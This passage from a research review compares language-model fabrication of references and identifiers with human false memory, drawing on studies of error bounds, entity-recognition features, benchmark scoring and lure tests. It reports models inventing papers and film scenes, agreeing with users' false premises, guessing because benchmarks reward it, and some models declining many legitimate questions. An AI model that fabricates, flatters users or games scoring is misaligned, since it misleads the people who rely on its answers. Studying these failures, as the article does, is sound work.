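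The sample is small and comes from one model, one field and publications in English. GPT-4.1 also picked the papers itself, so it might do worse on a random selection of obscure ones. Citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a reference appeared in the training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

One of Niimi's comparisons is also partly circular. The more-cited half of the full sample scored 1.245 on average and the less-cited half 0.725. But the 19 nonexistent papers have no citations, so they presumably all fell into the less-cited half and lowered its average. Without them, that half would average about 1.16. The correlation of 0.75 is better evidence that familiarity matters because it covers only real papers.

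### A floor on errors

For one class of facts, a model that faithfully imitates its training data cannot avoid such errors by learning that data better. Kalai and Vempala proved this in 2023, and Kalai and colleagues extended the proof in 2025 to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know".

The proof relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next observation will be something new is roughly the fraction of past observations that have occurred exactly once. If the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, this fraction, called the singleton rate, is 20%. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. A model that imitates the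 source will also produce birthdays for such people about 20% of the time, and nearly all of them will be wrong because it cannot infer the dates.

The 2025 version of the bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For the birthdays, E is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 0.015. The error rate is then at least 0.18 − δ, except in samples that arise at most 1% of the time. This lower bound applies even if the training data contains no mistakes.

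Calibration means that a model's probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ, the calibration error, towards zero, because training has not finished if scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the predictions. Later stages, which turn this base model into an assistant, have other goals and can make calibration worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before these later stages and less well calibrated after them.

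The bound therefore does not make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a database and outputs "I don't know" for every other question never fabricates. It is, however, badly calibrated as an imitation of human text. The bound also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with one correct answer that nobody could infer from the other facts, and that users ask about what the training data covers.

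Kalai and Vempala doubt that their bound explains invented references. Even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so few papers, apart from very recent ones, occur only once in the training data. They suggest other causes, such as limited room in the model's weights. Niimi's results are consistent with their doubt, since GPT-4.1 made errors in references to papers with thousands of citations.

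The argument probably fits individual slots better than whole references. A paper's title recurs wherever people discuss the paper, but its DOI occurs less often, and the code in a repository address such as `uc/item/1mw196tn` may well occur only once. Kalai and Vempala mention that developers remove duplicate text from training data, which would leave more identifiers that appear only once.

The 2025 paper also connects writing an identifier with recognising a valid one. Its recognition test mixes valid strings and random plausible errors in equal proportion, and counts the model as judging a string valid if it gives that string more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that if wrong strings far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated, its error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. Under those conditions, a model that misjudges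 10% of the strings will produce errors at least about 20% of the time. In the terms of memory research, a model with poor recognition will also produce false recall. Psychologists have no such theorem for people, and this test uses random false strings, whereas a lure experiment would choose the most tempting ones.

### Holding the candidate back

A person who thinks of *sleep* can still decide not to write it down. A model could do something similar if it had an internal signal that it lacked the relevant facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic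 or a tone.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Across all four types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. A known-entity feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-entity feature responded to the invented "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The invented titles are rather like the lures in a memory experiment because they change one part of a real title and keep its form. These examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how reliably the features detect near misses. The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features were more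 active for those.

To test whether the features influence behaviour, the researchers changed the activity inside the chat version of Gemma 2 while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smallest model, with two billion parameters, refuse almost every time. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent that feature. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The unknown-entity feature could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player.

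The interventions were large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, but Ferrando and colleagues also strengthened random features as a control. Effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The features came from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so they conclude that later training put an existing signal to a new use.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because a user's question activates a group of features that represent being unable to answer. If the question mentions something familiar, other features suppress that group and the model answers. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same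 question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, it said that Batkin played chess.

The default refusal fails when a name is familiar but the facts are missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper he had written. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined. The ImageNet paper exists, so the model misattributed a real title rather than fabricating one, but nothing in this mechanism would have stopped it from giving an invented title if that had been the most probable.

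The case resembles a source-monitoring error in people, but the evidence for this comparison is limited. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and both studies examined older models, mostly using questions about people, films and places.

If the mechanism does extend to identifiers, the riskiest requests should combine a famous name with an obscure detail, such as the DOI of a little-read article in a leading journal. The signal in Gemma 2 also arises at the entity's name, before the model starts its answer, so the decision to answer comes well before the last digits of a DOI. Writers on the web seldom break off in the middle of a DOI to admit that they don't know the rest. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". It has no true continuation,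 but training text hardly ever contains a retraction at such a point.

A record in Niimi's sample suggests that a model can also abstain on only some fields. GPT-4.1's reference to the nonexistent paper "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data" has authors, a year, a title and a real journal, but no volume, issue or page numbers. The model was allowed to leave fields empty, and it apparently did so where the values are arbitrary, while filling in the fields where it could produce something plausible, which made the paper look real.

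### Why guessing pays

Developers train their assistants to decline questions they cannot answer, and the makers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 have described doing so. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guessing largely to how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while one that abstains scores none. Guessing scores better however small p is, even for the DOI in the table, which has a one in 900 chance of being right.

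If a wrong answer instead loses k points, the expected score for a guess is p − (1 − p)k, which is above zero only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). With a deduction of one point, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. With a deduction of nine points, the guess must be more than 90% likely to be right. Some school examinations deduct marks to discourage guessing, and similar scoring is one proposed way to make models fabricate less.

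Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but it may still rate an admission of ignorance below an answer with some invented details. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the score when the search finds nothing.

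The mathematics here is trivial, as the researchers say. It is much harder to establish whether scoring is the main reason models still guess. The review documents how the field grades models, but it does not compare two models that differ only in how their developers rewarded them. In Niimi's experiment, the prompt also put more immediate pressure on the model to guess. It required five papers in a strict format with no explanation, which Niimi acknowledges effectively ruled out "I don't know" as a reply.

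### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately from knowledge in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics. The firm's hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, when it doesn't know the answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

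The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports an October rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

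Ignorance cannot explain the difference, because GPT-6.2 Astra answers a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A low rate does not imply much knowledge either. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, has the lowest rate, 1%, on a leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. But caution and knowledge can go together. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that, when Gemini 4 Carbon came out, it led the firm's combined index, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones.

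The rate can also change quickly within one family of models. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that developers can reduce guessing considerably without first filling the gaps in what a model has memorised. However, the test does not specifically cover DOIs or case citations, and a model that declines to answer a history question may still complete a reference when asked for one.

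The share of a model's answers that are false depends on both this rate and how much the model knows. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gets about 24% of all questions wrong, and 28% of the answers it gives are false. If the second guesses wrongly on only 4% of the rest, fewer than 3% of its answers are false, but it leaves 38% of all questions unanswered.

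## Word-list lure tests on language models

Several research groups have given language models the word-list experiment that Roediger and McDermott ran on students. The model receives the lists in its prompt and answers questions about which words were on them. The materials are much the same, but the students had to remember the lists, while a model normally still has them in its context when it answers.

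### Critical lures in the prompt

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six models with public weights. Each conversation opened with 12 word lists. The researchers then asked about one word in each of 168 messages, and the model was supposed to answer Z if the word had been on a list and M if it had not. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt, because small changes in wording or layout can change a model's answers. The lists came from an experiment in which people accepted 70% of the critical lures.

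In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 one list of 120 words that combined eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists. The table shows how often each model said a word had been on the list, with the students' results in the first row for comparison.

| Who took the test | Studied words | Unrelated new words | Critical lures |
|---|---|---|---|
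| Students (Roediger and McDermott, first experiment) | 86% | 2% | 84% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 99.8% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.1% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 99.8% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 98.3% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 5.3% | 11.4% |

The smaller Gemma model came closest to the human pattern, accepting a fifth of the lures and none of the unrelated words. However, its discrimination score (d′) between studied words and lures was about 3.7, compared with 0.09 for the students. The smaller Qwen model accepted more lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so its errors did not depend on the themes of the lists. The three largest models rejected nearly every word that was not on a list.

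Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's results as highly consistent with the human effect, which seems too strong. The model accepted lures only 6.1 percentage points more often than other unstudied words, and people show a gap of about that size even for lures whose lists they have never studied. Ruling out such a baseline difference for GPT-4.1 would require knowing how often it accepts the same lures after unrelated lists. Cao and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Both recognised every studied word and rejected every critical lure, although each took the test only once. On a separate task, remembering which person was in which place, both did worse than GPT-4.1.

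In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) obtained the same result with Qwen2.5-7B, which rejected every lure for 24 published lists in five runs. They attribute this to the model's access to the literal words. A person holding the printed list would do equally well. Models of this kind use attention, which compares the current token with every earlier token in the context. If *sleep* had been on the list, it would exactly match the *sleep* in the question, but *bed* and *tired* do not.

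In *Memory GAPS* (2024), Mistral-7B made no mistakes on an immediate recognition test, but on a delayed test it accepted some unstudied words and recognised fewer studied words than people do.

A yes-or-no score can also hide a weaker influence of general knowledge. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, gave models a list of about half the members of a category, such as birds, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "present" and "absent" for each member. Two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave "absent" a lower probability when the missing member was typical of its category. The researchers suggest that a model can confirm a word is present by finding it, but can infer that a word is absent only from not finding it, which leaves some uncertainty that typicality can influence. Four other models showed no significant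 effect, and the effect in Mistral and SOLAR was so small that the researchers could not say whether it leads to wrong answers.

### Generated identifiers with many partners

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues, on the fan effect, is closer to the problem of identifiers because it does not rely on related meanings. John Anderson described the effect in 1974. An item's fan is the number of studied facts in which it appears. People take longer to accept or reject a fact when its parts have a high fan, and they may also make more mistakes.

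In a first version, GPT-4.1 was given 32 person-place pairs to remember. It judged 99.1% of test pairs correctly when each person and place appeared once, and 91.5% when each appeared twice. Replacing the words with nonsense strings lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 96.8% at most, so the model evidently does not need meaningful material to do this task well.

For the larger version, the researchers wrote a program that generated new identifiers for objects and locations, so the pairings could not have been in GPT-4.1's training data. They used seven levels of fan (1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20), each with 20 objects and 20 locations. At a fan of 3, for example, every object appeared with three locations. The seven levels gave 980 studied pairs, which the test mixed with 980 false pairs made by recombining studied objects and locations. If object A appeared with location X and object B with location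 Y, a false pair might be A with Y. The researchers ran the experiment five times with new identifiers, for 9,800 test questions in all.

For each question they also computed a score from the model's output probabilities:

score = log [P(old) ÷ P(new)]

"Old" means that the pair was in the study list. A score above zero counts as a yes.

| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 0.970 | 0.988 |
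| False pairs accepted | 0.169 | 0.525 |
| Average score, studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average score, false pairs | −4.7 | 0 |

GPT-4.1's average score for a false pair corresponds to odds of about 110 to 1 against the pair having been in the list at a fan of 1, and to even odds at a fan of 20. As the parts gained partners, the model became more willing to accept any pair with frequently used parts, starting at a fan of 3, but it still recognized the real pairs. Its ability to tell real pairs from false ones was lower at a fan of 20 than at its best, though it did not fall with every increase in fan.

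GPT-4.1 also made more false alarms as the test went on. It answered all the questions of a run in one growing context, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.127 in the first 280 questions to 0.649 in the last 280. Later questions always had more text before them, so the researchers could not separate the effect of a question's position from that of the amount of preceding text. The rise does not explain the fan effect, because the researchers mixed the levels in random order, but the absolute rates would probably be lower on a shorter test.

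A more awkward problem is that the highest fan levels have too few unused pairs to serve as false ones. Twenty objects and 20 locations can form only 400 pairs, and at a fan of 20 the model studies all of them. At a fan of 12, it studies 240 pairs, which leaves 160 unused combinations when 240 false pairs are needed. The researchers must have filled these levels some other way, perhaps with repeated pairs or with parts from other levels. If the model had studied any of the supposedly false pairs, the figure of 0.525 overstates the errors. The levels up to 7 have enough unused combinations, so the early part of the rise is safer evidence than the final value.

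Human results show the same trend over a smaller range. Cao and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross in which false alarms rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, with no consistent fall in hits. In an earlier experiment by Wayne Wickelgren and Albert Corbett, going from a fan of 1 to 2 raised false alarms from 3% to 7% but also cut hits from 98% to 90%. Roberts and colleagues had found a related pattern in language models, using 26 pairings of people and places. Mistral's confidence that a pair was absent was lower when its person or place appeared in more of the pairings, while SOLAR showed this effect only for people.

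Two theories of human memory make different predictions about the effect of fan. In ACT-R, Anderson's general model of cognition, each item has limited activation to share among its associations, so a higher fan should weaken the evidence for real pairs. Global-matching theories hold that a test item seems familiar in proportion to its total similarity to everything studied, so the more often A and Y each occurred, the more familiar the pair seems, even if they never occurred together. GPT-4.1's results fit global matching better, though Cao and colleagues point out that quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

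Prolific authors, large journals and publisher codes have a high fan because each is linked to thousands of papers. If the result carries over, a model checking a long bibliography would be most likely to miss a false reference when its author and journal both appear in many of the other references.

### Removing the exact record

If models reject lures because they can look up the exact words, they should accept more lures when something blocks the lookup. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. Hybrid models have attention components, which keep a separate entry for every token, and recurrent components, which update a fixed-size summary as they process the text. The researchers ran a word list through the model and saved both the entries and the summary. They then asked the model whether an exact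 word had been in the list, with both records available or only one.

Each list had 8 to 10 words. The researchers tested every model on 100 lists paired with an associated lure, 100 paired with an unrelated missing word and 100 that contained the tested word. They ran the four smaller models three times. With both records available, no model accepted any lures. The table shows the results when only the recurrent summary remained.

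| Model | Words in the list accepted | Unrelated words accepted | Lures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98% | 10% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 1% | 89% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 72% | 0% | 45% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48% | 1% | 29% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100% | 0% | 72% |

Qwen3.5-9B's results were very close to those of Roediger and McDermott's students. With only the attention record, it accepted 1% of lures, and the two smallest models accepted 5% or fewer. Falcon-H1-7B was an exception, accepting 60% of lures with attention alone. It also accepted 56% of unrelated words, which looks like a general tendency to say yes once part of the model's memory is missing.

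Other tests indicate what the recurrent summary contains. Using the summary alone, the four smaller models never correctly answered a question about a value in a small dictionary from the context. They usually still followed an instruction in the context to answer in French. The summary therefore preserves the subject and manner of a text without making its individual items available. Fuzzy-trace theory makes a similar distinction between gist and verbatim traces, and the lure results are what it would predict for someone left with only the gist.

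Afendulev and colleagues also tested conjunction errors, with lists that included *sunflower* and *moonlight* but not *sunlight*. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such recombined words from the summary alone. It accepted 18% when the list contained only the first part, 5% when it contained only the second, and 10% when it contained neither. The other three small models also accepted recombined words most often, but Qwen3.5-27B accepted words with one studied part about as often as words with two. The summary was a poor guide even to compounds that were in the list, since Qwen3.5-4B recognised only 53% of them.

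Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, and this may cause some of the errors. The researchers addressed this objection in a second experiment that paired the attention record of one text with the recurrent summary of another, so that neither was empty. The models took facts from the attention record and the language of the answer from the recurrent summary. That experiment did not include word lists, so the unusual state may still explain some of the lure errors.

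Simpler networks that never had an exact record make the same kind of error. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* describes a small network trained on the words of simple stories, which stood in for a person's background knowledge. The network has to rebuild each list from a compressed code, and it adds related words, including the lure.

### Does similarity explain the effect?

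Ray Barman and colleagues think the cause is more general than any of these designs. Their argument starts from embeddings, which represent a word or passage as a long series of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Search tools use them to find relevant documents that share no words with the query. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

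cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) converted the 24 published lists into vectors with an embedding model called BGE-large. They treated a word as recognised if its similarity to the list exceeded 0.82. At this threshold, the system accepted no unrelated words but accepted 58.3% of the critical lures, compared with about 55% in people. The researchers emphasise that they did not adjust anything to get this match.

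*The Price of Meaning* adds a proof. Suppose the vector for *sleep* lies exactly halfway between those for *bed* and *tired*, and that a test word's score depends linearly on its vector, as cosine similarity does when all vectors have the same length. If *bed* scores 0.90 and *tired* 0.86, *sleep* must score 0.88. Any threshold low enough to accept both studied words also accepts the lure. More generally, if every studied word clears the threshold by at least a margin m, and the lure lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied words, then:

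lure's score ≥ threshold + m − δ

The system cannot reject the lure when δ is smaller than m. This result does not apply to a system that also keeps an exact record, as the tests with lists in the prompt confirm.

The proof is sound but does not explain the system's match with people. Ray Barman and colleagues state that all 24 lures satisfy the condition on δ, which means the system should have accepted all of them. It accepted only 14 (58.3%), so the condition must have failed for the other ten at the threshold used. The match also depends on the embedding model, since a second model, MiniLM, accepted only five of the 24 lures (20.8%). The two papers give different thresholds for the same BGE-large result, 0.82 and 0.864.

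The result is also somewhat circular, because to a large extent it reflects how psychologists chose the words. As *Optimal forgetting* points out, the lists consist of words that people associate with the lure. Embedding models learn from text, where associated words tend to occur in similar contexts, so *sleep* would be expected to end up near *bed*, *tired* and *dream*. A more demanding test would be whether similarity predicts which lists produce the most false memories in people, as backward associative strength does, but an average over 24 lists cannot show this.

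Other experiments more strongly support similarity as an explanation for human errors. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* (Petilli, Marelli and colleagues, 2024) presents software that builds word lists from vectors instead of people's associations, and these lists also produce false memories. *False memories from nowhere* used made-up words, which had no associations to draw on. The researchers estimated similarity with a language-based model that represents a string by its short letter sequences, and people falsely recognised more of the made-up words that were similar to the rest of their list. This finding is probably the most relevant to DOIs and package names, which can also share letter sequences.

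### From the prompt to the weights

All the chat models in these experiments had the list in their context, even in the lure test that Ray Barman and colleagues present under the heading of parametric memory. A high score shows that a model can check a word against text in its context, which is useful when someone pastes in a bibliography and asks whether it includes a certain paper. But most fabricated identifiers appear when the model has no such text and must rely on its weights.

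GPT-4.1 rejected nearly nine in ten lures, but it invented 19 of 100 papers in Niimi's study, where it had no documents to consult. A high score on word lists therefore does not show that a model avoids filling gaps from schemas. The hybrid models suggest that language models may fill gaps this way, because lures became effective as soon as the exact record was gone, and a language model's weights are also a compressed record of text it can no longer consult.

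Recognition tests can measure what a language model has stored in its weights. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), the researchers trained a model on a set of study sentences, then presented each one beside a new sentence. They counted a studied sentence as recognised if the model assigned it a higher probability than the new one. By varying how closely the new sentences resembled the studied ones, they could measure how much detail the model had retained. The same design would work with DOIs, pairing each trained DOI with an invented one that differs by a digit or a year.

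*The Price of Meaning* offers some evidence of interference in a model's weights, though not from a lure test. Qwen2.5-7B answered 14,267 factual questions without any documents. Its accuracy was 100% for questions with fewer than 50 close neighbours in a collection of Wikipedia text, 25.7% for those with 50 to 200, and 11.3% for those with more than 1,000. The researchers conclude that similar facts interfere with one another in the weights. They may be right, but they did not vary the number of neighbours experimentally, and questions with many neighbours may simply concern more obscure people and places that the model never learned about.

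## Lure tests with names that do not exist

Researchers can test what a model has stored in its weights by asking about a name that nobody uses, without giving it any text to consult. The name has to resemble real ones, since a model could reject an obviously odd string without using anything stored in its weights. It also has to be missing from the training data, which few developers publish.

### Building the names and checking them

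In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they swapped words between real names and checked the results against a taxonomic database and a list of 250,000 medicines. One result was the supposed animal *Penapis lusitanica*. For businesses, events and products, they had language models invent names, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and used a web search to confirm that the names did not exist. Because models often recognise their own inventions, two models proposed names and a third combined them.

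The researchers then asked 13 models for information about nearly 10,000 of these names, wording every question as if the name existed. The table shows how often some of the models answered as if the name were real.

| Model | Recombined names (species, medicines) | Invented names (businesses, events, products) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20% | 7% |
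| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 48% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 67% | 15% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 95% | 78% |

All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the invented ones, although the paper's discussion at one point describes the invented names as the harder set. The result resembles the conjunction errors that people make with words such as *blackbird*, because the recombined names are made of real parts. But the two sets also differ in subject, and models may be more likely to decline a question about a local bookshop than one about a beetle.

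A low rate in this table can reflect reluctance to answer as well as good memory. Bang and colleagues also asked the models questions that Wikipedia answers. The largest Llama 3.1 model declined 57% of them and the smallest declined 83%, while GPT-4o declined only 4%. The two Llama models therefore rejected false names partly because they declined many questions of any kind. Claude 3 Sonnet also declined 57% of the Wikipedia questions but accepted most of the recombined names, so reluctance is only part of the explanation.

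For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a larger set of 62,411 names. For medical, scientific and legal terms, they replaced half of the words in a real term with other words or with blends. *Nuclear chemistry* became *entermolecule chemistry*, in which *entermolecule* joins parts of *enteric* and *macromolecule*. For events, places and creative works, they attached a distinctive phrase to a common frame, which produced names such as "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded the 28% that occurred at least once. They later checked a sample with Google Search, which flagged 4.6% of the names as real, but excluding those hardly changed the results.

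### Asking whether a name exists

Jung and Gonen ask directly whether the name exists in some questions, and in others they treat the name as real and ask what it means, when it originated or where it is found. Across six models with public weights, the false acceptance rate was 16% for questions about existence, 33% for meaning, 22% for dates and 29% for places. The next table gives results for smaller sets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names of events, places and works.

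| Model | Terms: "Does it exist?" | Terms: "What does it mean?" | Events, places and works: "Does it exist?" | Events, places and works: "What is it?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 9% | 31% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 30% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion (low effort) | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
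| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 42% of the same terms when asked what they meant. The model evidently had information that it failed to use when the question implied that the term was real. A person asked why *sleep* was on a word list might likewise start explaining before checking whether it was there.

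Factors other than presupposition also affect how models respond. Llama 3.1 accepted 14% of the invented terms on the direct question but supplied a date for only 1%, although asking for a date also presupposes that the term exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate less when a question leaves less room for plausible answers. A request for a DOI presupposes that the paper exists and also requires a very specific answer, so these results don't show which influence would be stronger.

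The type of name also matters. When asked what names meant, the six models accepted an average of 47% of invented disease names, such as *hemophilia lymphoma*, but 22% of the names in another medical set, where coined words such as *Clutterine* are common. All six showed this difference. It may be another sign that real parts make a false name convincing, or it may arise because a meaning for *hemophilia lymphoma* is easy to guess.

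Jung and Gonen also found that models fabricated more about invented names that a language model assigned a higher probability, and about those closer to the real names they were based on. The correlations were only about 0.2, but they had the same sign in all seven models tested. This is fairly direct evidence that models fabricate more about false names that fit what they have learned, though fit evidently explains little of the variation between names.

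As in HalluLens, the models that rejected the most false names also tended to decline more questions about common real ones. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which a model had declined to treat a false name as real, and 11 of them still contained false information about something related.

### Scenes that are not in the film

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested false details about real works. They chose 1,000 highly rated films and tested models from five companies. In each conversation, they confirmed that the model recognised the film, asked for the model's favourite character and scene, and then asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" They then specified that they meant an explicit reference. *Good Will Hunting* has no such scene, but GPT described one anyway.

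About 11.6% of the films do mention Hitler or Nazis, so some of the confirmations were right. The rates below follow from the researchers' accuracy figures and cover both messages. The last column gives the discrimination score, d′.

| Model | Confirmed a reference in films that have one | Confirmed a reference in films that have none | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 77% | 34% | 1.2 |
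| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 52% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 65% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96% | 75% | 1.0 |

Dutta and colleagues describe Claude as strongly resistant and DeepSeek as weak. Claude certainly invented far fewer scenes, which is what matters to a user, but it also missed 70% of the real references. The five models were about equally good at telling the two kinds of film apart and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. (Even these d′ values are generous, because a confirmation counted as right whenever the film had a reference, even if the model described the wrong scene.)

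The models' answers also depended surprisingly little on how likely the detail was. When asked about a dinosaur instead, five models confirmed it for 36% of films on average after the first question, compared with 37% for Hitler. A dinosaur would be out of place in most films, so agreement with the user seems a better explanation than a schema for films.

In the main experiment, each model wrote two true and two false statements about every film and later judged its own statements without seeing the labels. All five judged more than 91% correctly. The researchers then showed each model its own false statements, presented as a user's favourite scenes. DeepSeek agreed that 64.6% of these scenes were in the films and Gemini 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT, 11.2% for Grok and very few for Claude. Most of the statements a model accepted were ones it had earlier judged false. Nobody checked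 the whole set against the films, so some of the supposedly false statements may be true, but that is unlikely to explain rates near 60%.

In a smaller trial using 162 of the most-cited research papers, the models resisted the lures well. They had presumably learned such famous papers well, so the trial is weak evidence of how they would handle obscure ones.

### A more typical protagonist

*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a preregistered study from July 2026 by the blogger shubhamg, examined an error that looks more like Bartlett's distortions. In an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, Jerry takes a lie-detector test because he won't admit that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. When shubhamg sent Claude Opus 4.8 a hastily typed question that correctly named Jerry as the one hiding that he liked the soap, the model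 replied in 19 of 30 attempts that it was George.

In one such reply, the model also gave George a girlfriend in the police and assigned George's best-known line to Jerry, so the rest of the scene fitted the wrong protagonist. GPT-4.1 did something similar in Niimi's sample when it gave volume numbers that matched its wrong years.

This is one person's small study of Claude models, and it rests heavily on that one question. shubhamg planned control questions in which the true answer was also the typical one, but never ran them. The same hasty style produced no errors on five better-known facts. Newer or stronger models did better on the *Seinfeld* question. Opus 5 made 2 errors in 30, and Fable 5 made none. Sonnet 5 also corrected the user wrongly, but it substituted Elaine or Kramer, who are not the show's typical liars, so a schema for George cannot explain all the substitutions.

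The study's original scoring program took the first character named in a response as the model's answer, so it sometimes recorded errors the model hadn't made. For Sonnet 5, it scored 12 of 13 wrong corrections as right because it checked only for Jerry and George. shubhamg replaced the program with a reading of each response, mostly by another Claude model. Testing identifiers by only searching the output for the correct string would carry a similar risk, since a model may quote an identifier in order to reject it.

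### Bait for package names

Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, distinguish induced from natural fabrication of package names. A fabrication is induced if the user asks for code that uses a nonexistent package and the model complies. It is natural if the model comes up with the false name itself. Induced fabrication is therefore closer to false recognition, and natural fabrication is closer to false recall, although people taking a recognition test are not usually told to use the item.

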